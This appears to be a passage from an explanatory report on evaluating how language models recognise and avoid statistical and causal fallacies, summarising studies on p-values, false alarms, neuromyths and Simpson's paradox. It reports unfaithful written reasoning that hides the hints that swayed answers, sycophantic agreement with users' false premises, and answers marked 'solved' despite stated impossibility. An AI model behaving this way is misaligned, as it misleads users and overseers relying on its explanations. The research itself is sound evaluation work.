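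The study also compared the models' exact wording, using a score from 0 for no shared vocabulary to 1 for identical word use. Models from the same company averaged 0.510 and models from different companies 0.481, a consistent but small gap. A reviewer would learn more by checking how an answer connects its terms than by confirming that it includes them.

### What scientists noticed in answers about their own papers

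In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied what specialists notice when they read a model's answers. They built a system that searches scientific papers for relevant sentences and passes them to Mixtral-8x7B, a downloadable model from 2023, which writes an answer with citations. Two scientists on the team asked it 68 questions about their own papers. They and three colleagues (another scientist, a language-model developer and a human-computer interaction researcher) sorted the faults into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (plausible inventions), incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

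Ten more scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then took part in the study. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In two-hour sessions, the experts read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought was wrong. They then went through the answers again with a 34-question checklist based on the error patterns.

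The table shows how many of the ten experts raised each of several errors related to coherence, clarity and terminology, with citation errors for comparison. The checklist column appears to count only problems that an expert had not already raised.

| Error | Without the checklist | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contradicts itself | 5 | 0 |
| Parts of the answer don't connect | 8 | 1 |
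| Too wordy or repetitive | 8 | 0 |
| Poor wording or grammar | 5 | 0 |
| Invented or misdefined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong notation | 1 | 1 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts readily noticed wordiness and disconnected answers, but they missed most of the invented citations, which a reader can catch only by looking up the reference. At first, one expert found a citation error because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. The study's table lists eight experts who found such errors once they had the checklist, but its text lists only five. The experts always used the checklist on their second reading, so some of the improvement may come from rereading the answers. They also found 34 questions tiring.

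Several answers sounded expert but were wrong. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and built a consistent explanation on that meaning. BVI stands for "blade-vortex interaction", and the noise occurs when a helicopter's rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. Another answer said that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are real optical terms, but the device works by diffraction.

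One answer described a method broadly correctly but wrote *p<sub>x</sub>* where the paper had *p<sub>a</sub>(x, t)*, so anyone who copied the equation would get it wrong. Another referred to points A and B without saying what they were. When an expert asked how diffractive optics are made, the system gave a mostly accurate description of their properties and uses but didn't answer the question.

The experts asked the system a mix of easy and hard questions, checked its numbers and equations against the papers, and in one case wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether it would go along with them. Most preferred "I don't have enough information" to a doubtful answer. Some wanted detailed answers and others called them wordy, so a grade for clarity depends partly on the reader.

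Stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors. The study's more lasting finding is that readers overlooked most of the false citations in answers about their own work.

### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

A valid argument in an answer doesn't establish that the model reached its conclusion that way. A language model produces each word through a long series of calculations, and the reviewer sees only the words. If the answer comes before the explanation, the explanation can't have produced it. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the answer, but so can anything in the prompt, and the explanation may not mention it. For example, Hosking and colleagues' authoritative answers sounded sure because of an instruction that the crowdworkers never saw.

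Experimenters can test for such influences by adding one on purpose. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always "A", then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose "A" even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. This and similar manipulations lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

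Newer models write out long working before they answer, but this working can omit things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave such models questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

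Citations can mislead in the same way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues instructed their system to use only the supplied papers and to cite them, but the model sometimes drew on its training when a question went beyond those papers. A reader who confirms that a cited paper supports a claim still can't tell whether the model took the claim from that paper.

An expert can judge a model's argument without knowing how the model produced it. A proof can be valid however the model arrived at it, and a false step will mislead a student even if the model didn't rely on it. But the expert can't safely infer from one good explanation that the model will get the next question right for the same reason. She can test that by changing the question. Suppose a model's explanation of p = 0.03 is correct. She could then ask it about a trial with p = 0.20. If the model's answer is that there is a 20% chance that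 the drug does nothing, its first explanation was a poor guide to how it handles p-values.

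## Recognising a fallacy in someone else's statement

A reviewer can also test whether a model recognises other people's mistakes, such as the claim that p = 0.03 leaves only a 3% chance that a drug does nothing. She can ask whether the claim is true and record the model's one-word label, or ask for a reason as well and grade the explanation. She can also write as someone who already believes the claim: "My trial gave p = 0.03, so there's a 97% chance that the drug works. How should I put that in a leaflet for patients?" Because the question is about the leaflet, the model has to notice the error and challenge it without being asked. A model that labels the claim correctly in the first test may still help to write the leaflet without correcting the error.

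### Greenland's 25 misinterpretations

For statistics, Greenland and colleagues (2016) provide a ready list of 25 such mistakes. Fourteen concern a single p-value, including the 3% misreading. Four are about comparing p-values or predicting the next one, five are about confidence intervals, and two are about power.

One false statement on the list is that two studies conflict if one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose two trials of the blood-pressure drug both find a drop of exactly 3 units. One trial has a standard error of 2, so its result is 1.5 standard errors from zero and its p-value is 0.13. The other has a standard error of 1 and a p-value of 0.003. A reader who sorts results into "significant" and "not significant" will think the trials disagree, but they found the same effect. To compare them properly, a statistician tests the difference between the results, which is zero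 here and so has a p-value of 1.

Another fallacy is that if none of the studies of a drug reach significance, the evidence as a whole supports the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues imagine five studies, each with p = 0.10. Fisher's method combines them by adding the natural logarithms of the five p-values and multiplying the sum by −2, which gives about 23. If the drug did nothing, a total at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time (a combined p-value of 0.01), so five nonsignificant studies can together provide fairly strong evidence that a drug has an effect.

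The list also includes the mistake of concluding that two estimates don't differ significantly because their confidence intervals overlap. For example, estimates of 3 and 12 with standard errors of 1 and 4 have overlapping intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 1² + 4², or about 4.12, and the difference of 9 is 2.18 times that, which gives a p-value of 0.03.

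A few entries are weaker tests of a model's understanding. "One should always use two-sided p-values" is false because some questions concern only one direction, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. But a model that accepts the statement may only be repeating a common rule of thumb, and a score out of 25 counts this mistake the same as any other.

### Right label, wrong reason

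Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, took 26 false statements from the Greenland article and gave them to three models from 2023 and 2024. Each model saw every statement with a good prompt, which put it in the context of null-hypothesis testing, and with a poor one, which only asked whether it was true or false. Converted from percentages to counts out of 26, the results were:

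| Model | Good prompt: rejected | Good prompt: explanation fully correct | Poor prompt: rejected | Poor prompt: explanation fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 18 |

On average, the good prompts led to 97% correct rejections and 85% fully correct explanations, compared with 73% and 54% for the poor prompts. So at least 10 of the 78 answers to a good prompt gave a correct rejection without a fully correct explanation, as did at least 15 with a poor prompt.

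Weise and colleagues conclude that performance depended more on the prompt than on the model. This holds for the two Llama models, which rejected eight or nine fewer statements when the prompt was poor, but GPT-4 rejected only two fewer. With poor prompts, the models did best on single p-values (82% rejected) and worst on power (50%), though the power figure comes from just six answers. Weise and colleagues don't report who graded the explanations or what "fully correct" required.

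Even specialists find it hard to write a good explanation. Greenland and colleagues argue that no interpretation of these concepts is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies of people and found that misreadings were widespread, even among those with advanced statistical training.

A 2026 preprint, *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, looked more closely at what models write after the label. It tested six model configurations through their ordinary chat interfaces on 25 false statements, presented either all in one message or one at a time. Some prompts asked only for a label, and others asked for a judgement and a correction. Most labels were right. Errors clustered on certain statements when the models received all 25 together, but were much rarer when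 the statements came one at a time, and some configurations then made none.

The explanations were worse than the labels. Answers that correctly rejected a statement often introduced a new fallacy. An invented example shows how this can happen:

"That statement is false. A p-value is the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Since 0.03 is below 0.05, we can conclude that the drug works."

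The label is right and so is the second sentence. The third leaves out the other assumptions behind the calculation, and "the data" should be "data at least this extreme". The last sentence treats the 0.05 cut-off as proof. The preprint reports both kinds of problem, neglected assumptions and ritual use of thresholds, among the most common. It also found overconfident readings of confidence intervals, and answers that mixed incompatible approaches to statistics. (In 2025, McShane, Gal and Duhachek examined threshold thinking in the inferences that models draw themselves.)

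A stricter reviewer will find more new fallacies. The preprint's glossary includes oversimplification and the unqualified use of either-or language, and a strict reviewer would find both in many textbooks. A reviewer might reasonably accept "the probability of the data" in an answer for a patient but not in one for a doctoral student. The claim that the drug works is more serious because either reader could act on it.

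A model's explanation is sometimes better than its verdict. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge research proposals, including some that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had given low marks for soundness. The models rated 67% of the weak proposals from 2022 and 80% of those from 2023 as sound. In some cases, they seem to have identified a weakness but given it too little weight. A grader who read only the verdict would not know that the model had found the problem.

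### What a test of false statements can't measure

Every statement in the Greenland list is false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. This makes some of Weise and colleagues' results hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 17 statements with the poor prompt and all 26 with the good one. The good prompt may have helped it apply what it had learned about p-values, or may just have made it more likely to answer "false" to anything. The number of fully correct explanations rose from 10 to 21, which favours the first possibility, but the list had no true statements to test whether the model would reject those too.

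Surveys of people have had the same weakness. In one part of *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, respondents read about a study with p = 0.01 and marked six statements as true or false. All six were false, so a respondent who marked every statement false could get a perfect score without understanding them. The survey in *Misconceptions of the p-value among Chilean and Italian Academic Psychologists* included two correct statements and eight false ones, and most of the psychologists had trouble with the correct one that interpreted the p-value as a probability.

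True statements used in this way are control items, and rejecting one is a false alarm. Imagine a test with 25 false statements and 25 true ones, and a model that answers like this:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| True statements | 10 | 15 | 25 |

On a test of 25 false and 25 true statements, one model rejects 24 of the false statements and 10 of the true ones. It detects 96% of the errors, but its false-alarm rate is 40% and its overall accuracy is 78%. A second model rejects 20 of the false statements and one of the true ones. It detects only 80% of the errors, but its false-alarm rate is 4% and its accuracy is 88%. A test made only of false statements would rank the second model below the first.

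False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If a student gives the first model a thesis with 100 statistical statements, 10 of them false, it will flag nearly all of the 10 but also about 36 of the 90 true ones. Almost four in five of its warnings will be wrong, and the student may introduce errors into correct statements by following them.

The control items also need to resemble the errors. If every true statement is a careful denial, such as "A p-value does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true", a model can score well by accepting whatever sounds cautious. A better control is a positive claim with a number in it, such as "If the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions were correct, a result at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time."

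Evaluators also need a rule for replies without a verdict. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) mixes flawed and valid engineering problems. It counts declining to give a required answer as a rejection, which is correct for a flawed problem and a false alarm for a valid one. If there is no readable reply, it counts a flawed problem as missed and a valid one as unsolved, so a model never gets credit for spotting a flaw because of a technical failure.

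### Studies with sound arguments as controls

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to review short statistical claims. Some claims contained impossible numbers, and others were valid and served as controls. One impossible claim reported a customer-retention rate from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. At a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. All six models criticised the impossible claims, but they also criticised every valid one, so Pradhan and Goley could not tell from the presence of criticism alone whether a model had recognised an error.

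They therefore counted how often a model identified the specific flaw. For the narrow interval, the six models did so in 95% to 100% of reviews. Another claim included a p-value smaller than its permutation test could produce. This test shuffles the data many times and counts how often a shuffle gives a result as large as the real one, so the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. No model identified this flaw more than 23% of the time, and two never did, although they would have received full marks if any criticism had counted as a detection.

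The models in Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues' *The Memory Trap* (2026) were much less likely to report flaws in sound arguments. The study gave five Claude models 296 arguments with a fallacy and 40 sound ones, and used another language model to judge the replies. When the models had no notes from earlier conversations, none reported flaws in more than 4% of the sound arguments. They did miss some real fallacies. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21%, and the newer Fable 5 missed 19%.

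But notes saved from an earlier conversation could sharply raise the false-alarm rate. In that conversation, a user described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained of getting reassurance instead of correction. The model could then save a note about this. When a new session included such notes, Fable 5 wrongly reported flaws in 54% of the sound arguments and Sonnet 5 in about 65%. Notes about users who had wanted kindness had a smaller effect in the other direction. With these notes, for example, Sonnet 4.6 missed 26% of the fallacies. There were only 40 sound arguments, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the rise in false alarms is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

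A false-alarm rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. The review prompt that Pradhan and Goley used invited criticism and produced it every time. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will behave for students should use prompts like those students write, along with any saved notes the model would normally see.

Models also differ in how harshly they judge statements overall. Nahar and colleagues asked volunteers and three models to rate the logical accuracy of news comments from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings. For fallacious comments, the human average includes only volunteers who saw no label about who wrote the comments.

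| Rater | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

Claude separated fallacious comments from sound ones least well, even though it gave the fallacious comments the lowest marks. It would have looked like the best detector if the study had used only fallacious comments. Some of its strictness towards the sound comments may be fair, because a comment that avoids the study's eight fallacies can still be a weak argument.

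Nahar and colleagues took their comments from the CoCoLoFa collection. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that the sound comments in CoCoLoFa are too easy to tell apart from the fallacies. Many fallacies misuse a legitimate type of argument. "My cardiologist says shares will rise, so I'll buy some" relies on authority, but so does "My cardiologist says this drug is safe for me, so I'll take it", which is sensible. A model that flags every appeal to authority will catch the first and wrongly reject the second. Singh and colleagues found almost no sound arguments like the second in the four benchmarks they examined.

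So they used an automated process to write new sound comments, along with a comparison set that differed only in the type of argument. A model flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own sound comments as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new ones. Artificial wording could explain some of this increase, but it would affect the comparison set too.

A false alarm may also come from a model's own mistake. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), models solved medical-physics calculations and also checked a colleague's correct results. A model that gets a calculation wrong will naturally disagree with a colleague who got it right. For seven models, excluding the five best checkers, *MedPhysBench* compared the actual false-alarm rate with the rate the model would have if it rejected every result that differed from its own answer. The two rates were within 2.7 percentage points of each other for five of the seven. DeepSeek V4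 Pro and Mistral Large 3 rejected far more correct results than they would have under that rule, so better arithmetic alone would probably not fix their false alarms.

### Errors buried in a question

A mistake usually reaches a chatbot as part of a request for help, because people rarely ask it to label a statement. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, studied this with myths about the brain, such as the belief that we use only 10% of it. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, the free versions at the time.

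The researchers first asked directly whether each of 20 myths and 16 true statements was correct. They then wrote questions a teacher might ask that took each myth for granted. One started from the 10% figure and asked for brain-training exercises to unlock the rest. They asked these questions alone, with a request for an answer based on scientific evidence, and with a request to correct unsupported assumptions. Two raters each put every version to every model seven times and recorded whether the reply went along with the myth. The error rates for the 20 myths were:

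| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The myth as a statement | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| A question that assumed the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| The question, with a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| The question, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

When asked about the true statements directly, the models got between 6% and 17% wrong, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Earlier surveys found that teachers typically get 40% to 60% of such myths wrong. But nobody has given teachers the embedded questions, so we don't know whether they would challenge the myths more often than the models did.

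Richter and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe, but they didn't test this against other explanations. A model may, for example, just answer the question without addressing the assumption behind it. The drop in errors after a request to correct assumptions shows that the models often had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, but it doesn't show why.

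The questions also varied in how plainly they stated the myth. The brain-training question stated the 10% figure outright. Another asked for teaching resources to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". According to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths*, all three models suggested visual materials without questioning the premise. The myth is that students learn better in their preferred style, but one of the study's true statements is that students *have* such preferences. A teacher could use "visual learners" to mean only students who prefer visual materials, although the mention of achievement suggests the myth.

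Richter and colleagues reversed the 16 true statements to make more false assumptions, so every embedded question contained an error, and a model that challenged every teacher would have had a perfect score. A fair control would be a question with a true assumption, such as "My teenage students are tired in the first lesson because their body clocks have shifted. Should I hold tests later in the day?" Without such controls, we can't tell whether asking the models to correct assumptions made them more accurate or only more critical.

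The same problem occurs in medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to identify the error.

Pradhan and Goley put both valid and flawed statistical claims into a workplace chat in which four sources gave different figures, then asked the model for its own estimate. When the other three sources disagreed with the one making the claim, an impossibly precise statistic increased that source's influence about 74% as much as a valid one did. The models had caught the impossibly narrow confidence interval almost every time when they saw it on its own, but they seldom questioned it in the chat. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned it in its written reasoning 15% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it endorsed the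 source anyway.

Asking the models to check the statistics had mixed results. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched the source being measured. They gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the influence of a source with impossible statistics fell by 0.45, but the influence of a source with valid statistics also fell, by 0.30. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism. The description fits GPT-5.4 less well, since influence fell by 0.22 for the source with impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for the valid one. For Qwen 32B, both sources gained influence. A real user could hardly supply such a checklist, because they would need to know in advance what kind of error the sources contain.

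## Avoiding fallacies in the model's own reasoning

A model may reject the statement "a trial with p = 0.06 shows that the drug doesn't work" and then write much the same thing when someone asks it to summarise such a trial. Unlike a true-or-false question, the request gives no hint of a possible error.

In October 2026, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* measured a gap of this kind using designs for beams and spinning disks, half of which had a load or speed beyond their physical limits. Claude Opus 5 had to calculate several quantities for each design and report "cannot solve" if any of them had no valid value. It reported 21 of the 40 impossible designs as solved, even though it stated in ten of those replies that the design was over its limit. When the prompt asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 impossible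 designs and none of the 40 sound ones. The newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in a similar test, so the gap isn't inevitable.

To test whether a model avoids a fallacy, an evaluator writes a question that invites the error without naming it. *SleuthBench* (2026) plants patterns in tables of data and asks how each feature affects the outcome. Some patterns draw on real research, such as pneumonia records in which patients with asthma died less often. Doctors seem to have sent these patients to intensive care sooner and treated them more aggressively, so asthma itself probably didn't protect them. *CausalGame* (2026) shows a model only the drones that survived, so a model that studies what the survivors have in common may misjudge what brings drones down.

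### Either side of 0.05

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, built a test around the 0.05 cut-off. Dichotomania is the habit of treating significant results as proof of an effect and all other results as proof that there is none. They used three questions that two of them had earlier put to researchers:

| Question | What the model reads | Keyed answer |
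|---|---|---|
| Description | Terminal cancer patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those in group B lived 7.5. | Group A's average was higher. |
| Prediction | In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. | A new patient is more likely to recover on drug A. |
| Decision | The same drug trial | Advise doctors to prescribe drug A. |

Each question included a p-value but did not mention significance. The values 0.049 and 0.051 fall just either side of the usual cut-off, and 0.099 and 0.101 fall just either side of 0.10, a looser cut-off that some researchers use. McShane and colleagues put each question to 12 models in August and September 2024, with 100 trials for every combination of model, wording and p-value. They later added o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. They instructed the models to reply with only the letter of an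 option.

This table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose the keyed answer to the prediction question:

| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.099 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 99 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
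| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 93 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nearly all the other answers were that it "cannot be determined" which drug gives the better chance. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest Claude model, did best, with perfect scores. But the keyed answer was option A in all three questions, so a model that habitually picked the first option would also score well. Such a habit may explain part of Claude 3 Haiku's result, although it did change its answers when the prompt included extra advice.

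The description question needs no statistics at all, because 8.2 is more than 7.5 whatever the p-value. When every option began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", most models nearly always got it right. Without those words, several did much worse. The next table compares their answers to that shorter version with their answers to the decision question:

| Model | Description, p = 0.049 | Description, p = 0.051 | Decision, p = 0.049 | Decision, p = 0.051 |
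|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 94 | 100 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100 | 2 | 80 | 0 |

Some scores that were high at p = 0.051 fell at higher p-values. GPT-4o recommended drug A 92 times at p = 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101. On the description question, Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 33 at 0.099 and o3-mini to 16. The worst answer to that question was that the two groups' averages were no different. Claude 3 Sonnet gave this answer in 1,566 of its 3,000 trials with the shorter version, although the prompt gave the averages as 8.2 and 7.5.

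McShane and colleagues also tested prompts that included either the American Statistical Association's six principles or only the principle that decisions shouldn't rest solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. They expected this to help, but it generally didn't. On the prediction question at p = 0.051, the six principles cut GPT-4o's count from 31 to 3, GPT-4o mini's from 99 to 10 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100 to 0. One exception was o3-mini, whose count rose from 0 to 37 with the single principle. McShane and colleagues suggest that a warning about p-values may lead a model to give them more weight.

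### Is "cannot be determined" a wrong answer?

The case for drug A comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with how plausible each possible effect was before the trial and updates this with the data. If every difference between the drugs, in either direction, was equally plausible beforehand, the plausible differences after the trial form a bell curve centred on the observed difference, with a spread equal to its standard error. The area under the curve below zero is the probability that drug B is better. A two-sided p-value is the combined area of two such tails, so this probability is p/2, and the probability that drug A is better is 1 − p/2. That gives 97.55% for p = 0.049, 97.45% for p = 0.051, and still 94.95% for p = 0.101.

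This looks like the misreading in which p = 0.03 means a 97% chance that the drug works, but here the assumption about the drugs is explicit. That assumption is strong, because treating every difference as equally plausible implies zero chance that the drugs are exactly equal. In the earlier example where 900 of 1,000 new drugs did nothing, most of those with a p-value near 0.03 were useless. A statistician who thinks most pairs of drugs are equally good could reasonably refuse to choose drug A. Another might hold that no single trial can determine what is true of a whole population.

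So "cannot be determined" is defensible. But the evidence at 0.049 is practically the same as at 0.051, so the same answer is almost certainly right for both. Eight of the 13 models went from 100 keyed answers to four or fewer between those two values. If reading the six principles makes a model more cautious, it should also be more cautious at 0.049, where GPT-4o still chose drug A every time.

The forced choice weakens this reply, because an answerer who can only pick a letter has to switch answers at some p-value. Someone who accepts the Bayesian calculation, but won't assert anything less than 97.5% likely, will switch at exactly p = 0.05 without misunderstanding what a p-value is. The models' explanations suggest a simpler cause. When McShane and colleagues asked for reasons, GPT-4o's explanation at 0.049 was that the difference was significant, and at 0.051 that there wasn't enough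 evidence to reject the null hypothesis. In a few trials with no p-value, its explanations still included the objection that the study didn't report significance. However, these explanations may not show how the model reached its answers.

The description question gives stronger evidence of a mistake, because 8.2 is more than 7.5 however much confidence an answer requires. For the prediction question, a better test would ask for a probability. A model could reasonably lower its answer from 98% at 0.049 to 97% at 0.051, but not to 50%.

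### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three questions on models from 2026. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates that newer models might do worse because they mimic human writing more closely. He bases this on o3-mini, which did worse than several older OpenAI models, but one small model is weak evidence. Reasoning models have changed a lot since then, so current ones may not produce the same results.

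Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did ask newer models for probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell, then saw up to 16 related experimental results. After each result, they estimated the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Both tended to give supported hypotheses higher probabilities than unsupported ones. But by the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, neither was significantly better than a forecaster who always said 50%. The models also changed their estimates by more than each new result justified, and the order of the results affected the estimates. Igoe and colleagues didn't test for a jump in the estimates at p = 0.05, but the same format could be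 used to do so, since many of the results included p-values.

### A paradox with and without hints

Du, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested a wider set of errors with a benchmark called CausalPitfalls. One of them is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within each subgroup. Here is an invented example, with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients:

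| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 640 of 800 (80%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Older | 60 of 200 (30%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

The treatment seems to help, but both younger and older patients did worse with it. It looks good overall because most of the treated patients were young, and young patients usually recovered anyway. To correct for age, a statistician can estimate the recovery rate if everyone received the same care. Half of the 2,000 patients are young, so treating everyone would give 55%, the average of 80% and 30%. Treating nobody would give 62.5%. Both estimates are correct only if age is the only relevant difference between the treated and untreated patients.

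CausalPitfalls has 15 challenges like this, each with five prompts that give progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest prompt names the variable to adjust for, suggests how to adjust, and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. The models either answered directly from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it. Their average scores across the challenges, as percentages of the available points, were:

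| Model | Most hints | No hints | Most hints, with code | No hints, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60 | 18 | 55 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46 | 17 | 53 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 | 9 | 37 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 8 | 46 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 9 | 50 | 12 |

The models could do much more of the analysis when the prompt told them what to look for. Code helped some of them but didn't remove the gap. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date.

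Part of the drop may come from differences in what the prompts request rather than from missing the paradox. The easiest prompt also asks for 95% confidence intervals and a recommendation, but the hardest doesn't. If the rubric gives points for those, a model could lose points on the hardest prompt for omitting things it wasn't asked to include.

GPT-4o graded all the answers. Three statistics PhD students also graded 150 of them, and GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the available points. This is a large error for one answer when typical scores without hints are 8% to 18%. It matters less for the average scores, unless GPT-4o consistently marked too high or too low.

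### Changing one detail

The questions with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 differ in only one detail. If a detail that shouldn't matter changes the model's answer, an evaluator has found a fault without deciding which answer is correct. Du and colleagues used the same approach. They generated data in which a drink improved people's health, and other data in which it harmed them. They then gave the drink either a healthy-sounding name, HealthPlus, or an unhealthy-sounding one, UltraSugar, without changing the numbers.

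GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time, calling HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. A name can be a fair clue about a real drink, but it shouldn't outweigh hundreds of rows of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so its answers didn't depend on the name, but it was wrong both times the drink was harmful. Answers to a pair of questions can be consistent and still wrong, so evaluators also need some questions with a known answer.

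In another test, Du and colleagues gave three models figures for temperature, ice cream sales and drownings. In one set, hot weather raised both sales and drownings. In the other, all three columns were random and unrelated. The models gave temperature as the cause both times. Anyone who had seen only their answers to the first set would have thought they had analysed the data.

An evaluator can also change a detail that *should* change the answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a sheep. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, which wins two times in three. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) has a version in which the contestant wants a valuable golden sheep instead, which the host can't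 tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees the ordinary sheep.

Imagine six games, with each prize behind the contestant's first door in two of them:

- If the golden sheep is behind the first door, the host can only reveal the ordinary sheep, which happens in both games.
- If the ordinary sheep is there, the host can't reveal it, so neither game matches what the contestant saw.
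- If the car is there, the host reveals the ordinary sheep in one of the two games on average.

That leaves three games, and in two of them the golden sheep is behind the first door, so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer and advised switching.

Avena and colleagues tested eight models from families such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability problems and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes without changing their structure, accuracy fell by more than 20%. The models had probably seen the originals many times in training.

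A mistaken suggestion from the user also lowered accuracy. A wrong answer alone cut it by 11% on average, and a wrong answer with an invented justification cut it by 7%. When the justification was a mistake that one of the models had made earlier, accuracy fell by 34%. People who ask a second chatbot for its opinion might want to leave out the first chatbot's answer.

### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

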